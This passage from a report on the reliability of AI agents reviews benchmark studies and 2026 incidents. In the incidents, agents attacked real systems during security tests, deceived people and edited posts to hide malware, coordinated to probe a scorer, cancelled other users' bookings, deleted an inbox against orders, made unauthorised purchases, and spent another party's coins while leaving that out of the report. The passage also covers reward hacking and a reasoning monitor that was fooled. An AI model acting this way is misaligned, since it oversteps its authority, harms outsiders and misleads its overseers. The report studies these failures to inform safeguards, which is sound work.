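| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| No rule broken | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

The success rates and rule-breaking figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 78, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five. If so, the consistency scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The rise in successes from 16 to 62 is too large to be luck, but the drop from seven tasks with mixed results to five could easily be.

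By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5, a fairly recent agent, must have solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks on all three runs (a pass^3 of about 70%) and 23 or 24 at least once (a pass@3 of about 90%). Most of its failures were on tasks it got wrong more than once, which fits the earlier evidence that failures depend more on the task than on chance. Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent, mainly because it failed almost every time.

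Calibration improved a great deal from Claude 3 Haiku, which was far too confident, to GPT-5.5, whose confidence ratings came close to its actual success rate. But GPT-5.5's overall predictability score was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by giving a rating of 79.5% after every task. Its ratings reflect how often it succeeds much better than they identify which attempts failed.

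Progress was slower on GAIA. The dashboard shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve more tasks than the models they replaced but are no more reliable. Discrimination has stagnated, and in some recent models it has got worse. Rephrasing the request also hurt performance more than it did on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. A similar misreading can send an agent that searches the whole web in an entirely different direction. A payment agent is closer to the airline case if it works from a fixed list of payees, and closer to GAIA if it shops across the open web.

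Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, and often less so. The paper's explanation is that a more capable model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs can differ more. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but perform them in a different order. The order might not matter when booking a flight, but it would for an agent that is supposed to check an account balance before sending a transfer.

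### Wrong charges and refunds

On τ-bench, the judge checked whether agents had exposed other people's data, cancelled or changed bookings without permission, skipped identity checks, given in to pressure to bend the rules, or made financial errors. Financial errors were the most common violation across all the models, and meant refunding more than the customer had paid or issuing a credit or charge for the wrong amount.

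Newer models broke far fewer rules. On the reading of the scores above, Claude 3 Haiku violated at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. GPT-5.5 therefore showed no visible improvement over GPT-5.2, though the numbers are too small to conclude that progress has stopped. Most violations were low or moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, slightly worse than medium.

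Rabanser and colleagues attribute the financial errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic. That is plausible, since the right refund can depend on the fare class, the original payment method and the number of passengers. But the paper doesn't test this explanation, and an agent could also get a refund wrong by misreading the policy, for example by treating a non-refundable ticket as refundable. A calculator would fix only the arithmetic errors.

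The judge's verdicts are somewhat uncertain because the judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model weaker than most of the agents it assessed, and it had to spot wrong amounts in long conversations. Rabanser and colleagues list checks by human reviewers as future work. A weak judge would probably miss some errors and flag some that weren't there, so the broad fall in violations is more trustworthy than any small difference between two models. The severity grades also don't depend directly on the sum involved, so a bank couldn't use the published scores to work out how much money went astray.

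### Gaps in the tests

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, a narrow basis for judging agents whose tasks range from booking flights to trading shares. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and the same models might behave more or less consistently with a commercial product's scaffold. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

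They also tested each kind of disturbance separately. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes measuring repetition, rewording and tool failures together. This produces what Gupta calls a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of runs, ε is how much the task has been altered, and λ is how badly the tools are failing. Users may well meet all of these at once. For example, when a bank's service is slow, a customer may send a hurried message full of typos, and the agent has to cope with both.

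The Princeton study does not cover deliberate attacks, so an agent that scored 1 on every measure could still send its user's money to an attacker after reading a web page that contains a well-written prompt injection.

"Reliability" has a looser meaning here than in engineering, where it usually means the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit general agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or listed the situations an agent may encounter. Both tasks are easier for a platform with a narrow product. If an agent only pays invoices from approved suppliers, the platform can define a failure as any payment with the wrong payee, amount or date, and can sample test cases from the invoices it receives.

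### Does consistent behaviour mean correct behaviour?

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether an agent's consistency is a sign of accuracy, which would make consistent agents easier to trust. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

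The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but less consistent in the details they supplied to those tools, such as search terms and dates, scoring 0.69. Agents got the task right 90.2% of the time when their choice of tools was stable across the ten runs, compared with 61.2% when it was less stable.

Variation in the details of tool calls had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. Many of the differences were trivial, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice". But none of the simulated tools made payments. The details of a payment include the payee and the amount, and differences in these would not change Lee's measure of drift or a score based only on the choice of tools.

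The tasks may also explain some of the link between stability and success, because a clear request is easier to complete and gives the agent fewer reasonable ways to proceed. When Yagubyan's requests were deliberately vague, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the agents became less consistent in both their tools and their details. All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also now old.

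The timing of the differences could still help a platform. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60% of the time. An agent paying a bill normally begins by looking something up, so comparing runs at that stage would come before any money moved, though it would miss the other 40% of divergences.

Mehta's study used harder questions and more runs. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered 200 questions ten times by searching a small collection of documents. A model was right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41% to 65% of the time where it followed four or more.

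On the hardest questions, though, consistent answers were often wrong. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and its answer was scored as wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were actually correct and differed from the official answer only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 genuine errors. A high error rate in this group was partly inevitable, because Mehta defined a question as hard if the models averaged under 40% on it. Across all 200 questions, each model was consistently wrong on between 5.5% and 10%, which is a better guide to the size of the problem.

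This kind of error may make up a growing share of mistakes as agents improve. It accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, the least consistent of the four. After Mehta adjusted for question difficulty, consistency no longer predicted whether Claude was right, because Claude was so often both consistent and correct that there was little variation to analyse.

Agreement between runs is still better evidence of whether an answer is right than the agent's stated confidence. Mehta compared how well the two picked out wrong answers on 100 questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and agreement between their runs scored between 0.65 and 0.74. The Princeton predictability scores rely entirely on stated confidence, so they may understate how well a platform could predict failures by running the agent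 several times.

In Mehta's data, agreement between runs was most useful for deciding when not to answer. Taking a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it from between 74% and 82% to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but those three left about 40% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. A rule like this for payments would send many cases to the user, and about one in eight of the answers that passed would still be wrong if the error rate were the same. Paying a familiar bill is probably easier than Mehta's questions, but a platform would need its own data to know by how much.

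Mehta also shows that a single attempt at each task is a poor basis for choosing an agent. One-run tests simulated from the full data ranked models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

### Would better models make these measures unnecessary?

One objection to studying reliability separately is that it is the same thing as capability. An agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should focus on making models more capable, and reliability will follow.

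The objection has real mathematical support, even for agents that are less than perfect, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80% and 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that the argument holds as accuracy approaches perfection but is of little use before then. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can pose very different risks, depending on whether their failures are confined to a known set of tasks. High accuracy on a benchmark may also drop sharply when the wording changes.

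Results for newer models don't yet refute this reply. The Princeton dashboard includes no models released after May 2026, but Snorkel AI, which sells training data, covers several later ones on its *Knowledge Work* leaderboard. On its version of a test called Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of 122 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Those figures measure success rates, not consistency. The test is also meant to be hard, so an agent that fails half of it may still complete a routine errand, such as ordering coffee, correctly 999 times in 1,000.

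The objection is strongest for routine errands, where a platform may learn little from measuring outcome consistency once the success rate is that high. The number of payments and the severity of mistakes still matter. An agent with a 99.9% success rate has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 independent payments, and the success rate doesn't show whether that mistake will be buying a duplicate bag of coffee or transferring the user's savings.

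## What have agents done that nobody asked them to do?

A success rate measures how often agents finish their tasks, and can miss what else they did. If an agent sells a user's shares to pay the electricity bill, it has completed the task, but the sale is still an unsanctioned action, meaning one the user or operator did not authorise, even if nobody expressly forbade it.

The best-documented cases come from the summer of 2026, when agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real people and companies. None of the tests was about payments, but investigators had detailed, if sometimes incomplete, records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. People rarely have such records when an agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

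### The AI Security Institute incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which involved seven models.

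In the most serious run, the agent used Mythos 5, a restricted model made by Anthropic. According to extracts from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent chose a project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, apparently mistaking the project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, looked up the project's maintainers, and invented identities to vouch for the change. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated machine where a member of the public who was suspicious of the code was testing it.

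Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the first two models had the same underlying rate and every run were independent, a gap this large in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rate of one in five may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this alone. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence that the other models are safe. They averaged about nine runs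 each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and the agent kept looking for a way to complete it. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, had switched off the model makers' filters against hacking, and had no live monitoring designed for the test. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it saw no clear need to say this to models with safety training.

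The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents acted this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, or when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified security flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

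Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Early reports, such as one by The Decoder, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion by analysing 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work. About 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

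The agents were interested in the scorer because they wrongly thought it would reject flags obtained by cheating. Between 30% and 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into using the specified flaw, but within hours agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their records for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag.

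Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried. Agents occasionally showed restraint. In one case, two agents were using a hacked machine when one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. The other vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

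Some agents also agreed to ruin their own chances of passing to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was maximising its own score. A researcher pointed out that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigation did not cover whether that training caused the behaviour.

These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records, so they used AI agents to read them and did not check the classification of motives in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, though only about 5% of the attacking agents used it. Most of the others used a research prototype that was never intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn about the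 scorer, but the 60–30 split is only a rough estimate, especially since the two motives often overlapped.

### Cases from ordinary use

News reports in August 2026 described a man in Melbourne, named only as Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the gym's system let it cancel other people's places, tested this by removing the person who was first on the list, and told Andrew he was now third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it said it couldn't. The agent had also booked him into a class months before the gym's rules allowed, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*.

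Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. An agent that handles money could make the same mistake by sending a large transfer when someone only asked whether it would go through. A platform can reduce this risk by letting agents check a transfer without sending it.

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* also mentions an assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's email inbox despite many orders to stop. The executive had told it to confirm before acting. The blog AI Weirdness discusses an agent that published angry posts attacking a person by name. Six days later, someone claiming to be its operator came forward and denied having asked for the posts. The instructions this person shared were not obviously hostile.

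These stories rely mostly on the accounts of the people involved. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and his original blog post, which appears to have been taken down, lacked some of the details in press reports. Engadget suspects that some such stories serve as marketing, because an agent that goes too far sounds powerful.

The two-week *Agents of Chaos* experiment is better documented. Besides the case of Ash, an agent that cut itself off from its owner's email, Shapira and colleagues recorded at least ten significant security breaches. Several times, an agent obeyed someone with no authority over it, as Ash did when a stranger approved the email reset. A payment platform that requires approval for large transfers therefore also has to verify who is approving them.

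### Telling the explanations apart

These actions have at least four plausible explanations: a badly specified task, excessive persistence, training that rewards results, and instructions the agent has lost. They need different remedies. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

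In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its task had nothing to do with money, but along the way it needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. Anthropic (2026) replayed this and other runs from chosen points, changing what the model had read to see whether it would act differently.

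Agents may do things nobody asked for because their task was badly specified. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which recalls stories where a genie grants exactly what someone asked for and not what they meant. If poor instructions are to blame, a solvable task with clear limits should prevent the problem. Poor instructions seem to explain much of another incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An agent paying one of two suppliers with similar names could make the same kind of mistake, and a clearer instruction would probably help.

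Clear instructions did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. The agents knew they were supposed to use only the specified flaw, but many worked extremely hard to get around that rule.

**Excessive persistence.** An agent may understand a limit and still carry on because it is already committed to a plan. Anthropic tested this by inserting text into Mythos 5's context reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action. That fell to 55% when the model took one turn in between, and to 40% when it took three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The wording was the same each time, so poor wording cannot explain the decline. A platform that relies on reminders should repeat them just before each payment, though even with a reminder that recent, Mythos 5 carried on 10% of the time.

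Developers train agents partly by trial and error, rewarding attempts that pass an automated check. If an agent can pass by cheating, it may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward-hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

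This shows that such training can produce an attack of this kind, but not that it produced the real one. A general willingness to break rules doesn't explain the results well either, because Mythos 5 did badly in Anthropic's other simulations but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models. It searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, but found no single cause, and the habit did not become more common during training.

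**Lost instructions.** A long session can outgrow the context window, and the scaffold may then replace earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before deleting anything", the model no longer has it. This could explain the inbox deletions, at least those made before the executive started ordering the agent to stop. Engineers can check the saved text that the model received just before it acted. If the instruction was missing, they can restore it and replay the case. If it was there, persistence is the more likely explanation, since the reminder experiment shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction from only three turns earlier.

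Suppose an agent is told to pay a supplier from a firm's operating account, finds too little money there, and takes the rest from the payroll account. Engineers could replay the case with enough money in the operating account to see whether the shortfall mattered. They could then restore the shortfall and add a rule against using other accounts, placing it at the start of the session in one run and just before the payment in another. If the rule works in both places, the original instructions were probably too vague. If it works only just before the payment, the agent is either losing the earlier rule or overriding it, and engineers can tell which from the saved context. Running a different model in the same scaffold would show whether the problem is specific to one model, but not what in that model's training caused it.

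Each version needs many replays. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

An agent's own account of its motives is weaker evidence than these experiments. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as coming from real systems in only 1% of its steps.

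Adding strong hints that the internet was real also changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the hints and 88% with them, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from attacking by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

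### Did the tests produce the behaviour?

Sceptics attribute these incidents more to the tests than to the agents. AISI told its agents to hack something, gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that would normally block hacking. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

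The *Agents of Chaos* experiment also partly supports the sceptics. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents ways to start work on their own, and were surprised by how little the agents used them. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. But the agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may be more persistent.

Nobody in the gym or inbox cases had asked for an attack or was running a security test. Anthropic also found unsanctioned behaviour in simulated work that involved no hacking, such as software engineering and data processing. The agents could not finish these jobs without testing or crossing the boundary of their permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 70%. Newer models tried less often, Claude Opus 5 in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

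In those jobs, as in the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, the agent's route was blocked. This happens often when agents handle money, because cards get declined, balances run short and shops turn away automated buyers. The percentages don't apply to payments, since Anthropic designed the jobs to tempt the models. But the results suggest that a platform should test what its agents do when a purchase is refused, as well as whether they can complete an ordinary one.

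Turning the filters back on would help less with payments than with hacking. The filters that AISI disabled look for cyberattacks, and a transfer from the wrong account doesn't resemble one. Anthropic's coding product has a broader safeguard that checks each proposed action for unintended harm, and it would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A payment monitor should check the payee, the amount and the source of the funds against what the user authorised, whatever reason the agent gives.

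The sceptics have a stronger argument about frequency. Nobody knows how many errands agents complete uneventfully for each story like Andrew's, and the true rate in ordinary use could be very low. But even a low rate can produce regular incidents on a large platform. If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users gave it one errand a day, and one errand in 100,000 led to an unsanctioned action, there would be about 25 such actions a day.

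## What has gone wrong when agents handled real money?

Public reports of agents misspending money are still few, and most involve small sums. The largest loss on paper came in February 2026, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 and instead gave away a holding worth several hundred thousand dollars. News stories still use it as the standard example and have given at least three explanations for it.

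### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, the open-source agent program. On 20 February he gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, along with an X account and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash announced that the agent would try to become a millionaire and that he had told it to make no mistakes. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash, Pash remembers telling it to be itself and have fun. Neither instruction limited how much the agent could send to anyone.

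Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins, and a share of the trading fees. When someone on X begged the agent for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the coins to that person and post a mocking comment.

On 22 February Pash noticed that the agent had done nothing for six hours. It had written a tool call with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allows. The faulty call was now part of the conversation, so the provider rejected every further request before it reached the model. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts to its memory files and then replaces older messages with a summary, but only when the context window is nearly full. Both steps also need a working model. Pash tried to force a summary, got the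 same error, and had to start a new session.

The agent's files survived, including its personality, list of tools and long-term notes. It had never written down that it owned 52 million LOBSTAR, so only the old conversation contained that fact. OpenClaw could no longer load that conversation as a working session, but the agent could still read it as a log, and Pash told it to catch up that way. The agent recovered its habit of sending coins to beggars but not the knowledge that it owned the LOBSTAR.

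An X user called treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance, which showed 52 million coins. It mistook the whole balance for the coins it had just bought, and sent them all. If it had also checked the balance before buying, it could have worked out how many coins it had bought.

Better notes would have helped, but notes are an unreliable record of a balance that can change without the agent doing anything. Strangers had put the coins in the wallet and could have added more at any time. A platform can avoid this problem by reading balances from the account and giving them to the agent at the start of every session and again before each payment.

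### Competing explanations

Many readers heard that the agent had misplaced a decimal point. ForkLog traces this idea to an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 coins but misread a raw figure from some software and sent 52.439 million. This is plausible because blockchain software often stores amounts as whole numbers of very small units, so a program has to put the decimal point in the right place.

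The theory gets little support from the fact that 52,439 coins were worth roughly 4 SOL. That figure is just the amount sent divided by a thousand, and a thousandth of any holding worth $250,000 to $450,000 would look like one of the agent's usual gifts. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the transfer emptied the agent's holding, since a sensible amount multiplied by a thousand would match the full balance only by coincidence. Under Pash's account, the two would match exactly because the agent sent whatever the balance showed.

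His account doesn't explain why a balance of 52 million coins didn't look wrong to the agent, when $300 would have bought only about 36,000 at SolanaFloor's valuation. The agent could have misread the decimal point. A balance of 52,439 would have looked like a reasonable purchase, and the agent would still have sent everything. Both mistakes may have happened. The balance the software returned and the exact text of the transfer call would settle the question, but Pash quotes neither.

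Other reports describe a misunderstanding. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* uses the case as an example of an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. The OECD's incident record, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, whose text is labelled "AI generated", attributes the transfer to the agent's misreading of the stranger's request. Little evidence supports this explanation, since the agent bought about the amount the man had asked for. In its own post, the agent said it had tried to send "four dollars", which might mean it confused dollars with SOL, but a $4 gift does not match the $300 purchase.

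The right fix depends on the cause. Software that converts the units would address a decimal error, and clearer requests would address a misunderstanding. Neither would help an agent that reads every figure correctly but lacks information about which coins it already owned.

### How much did the agent lose?

The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at about $450,000. Timing may explain much of the gap. ForkLog values the coins at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 by the time of publication. But SolanaFloor says they were already worth $441,000 at the time of the transfer.

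The recipient sold the coins within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. The price fell as he sold because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The agent would have had the same problem if it had tried to sell quickly, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what it gave away. The coins had cost Pash only $300.

The mistake also attracted so much attention that trading fees lifted the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. SolanaFloor reports that some traders wondered if it was a publicity stunt. The blockchain shows the transfer happened, but the explanation comes from Pash, whose agent profited from the publicity. In his favour, his account is technically detailed and not very flattering. He admits that he was running an old version of OpenClaw and knew about the risk of losing context when he restarted the agent.

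### Operator's eggs and the Davos sponsorship

In February 2025, an early OpenAI agent called Operator bought something when its user had only asked for a price. The user, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler, tells the story in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to several grocery services so that it could search. He didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

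Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, other fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler found out about the purchase from an alert on his credit card app. Operator also reported it, but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. OpenAI also promised to improve how Operator detected ambiguous situations in which it should ask, so the decision to ask apparently depended at least partly on the model. The later agent in ChatGPT also asks before making purchases, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank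 transfers, as AARP reports. The approval step in ChatGPT Wallet does not depend on the model.

Sebastian Heyneman's agent ran up a much larger bill just by sending messages. Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to a March 2026 New York Times report that appears in The Star's *AI agents* (2026). One evening in January he asked an agent on a service called Tasklet to arrange it, then went to bed. The agent texted people connected with the event and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

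This went against Heyneman's instructions, and he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid about $4,600 to attend. He got something he wanted for some of that money, so it's hard to say how much the agent's mistake cost him.

A spending limit on a card would not have prevented this, because the agent never used a card. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but having it check with the user before sending any. That would probably have prevented the sponsorship deal, but it would also have stalled the negotiation at the first email until Heyneman woke up. A platform could instead hold only the messages that accept a price, but these are difficult to recognise when people agree with phrases like "sounds good".

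*Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes advertising tools, rather than agents, that offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

In September, a technology YouTuber in Toronto named Matt Robb let Meta's Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* gives the price as 15 Canadian dollars. When the buyer arrived and sent a photograph of the entrance, he received an automatic reply falsely saying that Robb was there. The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse explained what had happened only afterwards.

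Early coverage, including TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, presented this as an agent acting without permission. Robb later went through the logs with Meta, and SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked during setup to send messages to buyers. The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. But he had expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings, but Robb says it promised to explain the permission more clearly.

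A clearer permission screen might have prevented the unwanted visit, but not another error that Robb described to the Associated Press. According to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, Muse proposed a price $100 below the minimum he had set. Meta admitted the mistake but didn't explain it. Because Robb had given Muse a specific number, ordinary software could have checked the proposed price against it before the message went out.

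OpenAI disclosed a different kind of case in October. On 26 June, one of its internal research models was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and had to install programs on a test network, where developers experiment with coins that have no monetary value. The model had no funded wallet and could not get free test coins in the usual way, so it found someone else's wallet that it could open and spent its coins.

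The model had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then decided that the coins were worthless and effectively abandoned. Its final report did not mention where they came from. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* adds that OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September. In a statement quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, OpenAI said the incident showed that a model may decide an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's permission.

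Nobody lost money, and the model might have behaved differently if the coins had been valuable, since their worthlessness was part of its reasoning. Still, like the agents in Anthropic's simulated jobs, it crossed a boundary when its permitted route was blocked. The incomplete report is at least as worrying, because a user who relied on it would have thought everything had gone as planned.

### Comparing the causes

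| Case | What the agent was there to do | What went wrong | Could anyone undo it? | Was there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | Find a price, using accounts with saved cards | It bought the eggs without asking | Perhaps, by cancelling the order or disputing the charge | No |
| Davos, January 2026 | Arrange a speech by messaging people | It agreed to a price against instructions | Partly: Heyneman paid $4,600 instead of the full bill | None known |
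| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Spend from a crypto wallet as it chose | It mistook its whole balance for a small purchase | Only if the recipient returned the coins | No, though a stranger asked for money |
| OpenAI test coins, June 2026 | Install programs on a test network | It spent someone else's coins | Only if someone replaced the coins | No |
| Muse, September 2026 | Message buyers on the seller's behalf | It made a deal the seller expected to approve | The sale fell through, but the buyer had the address | No |

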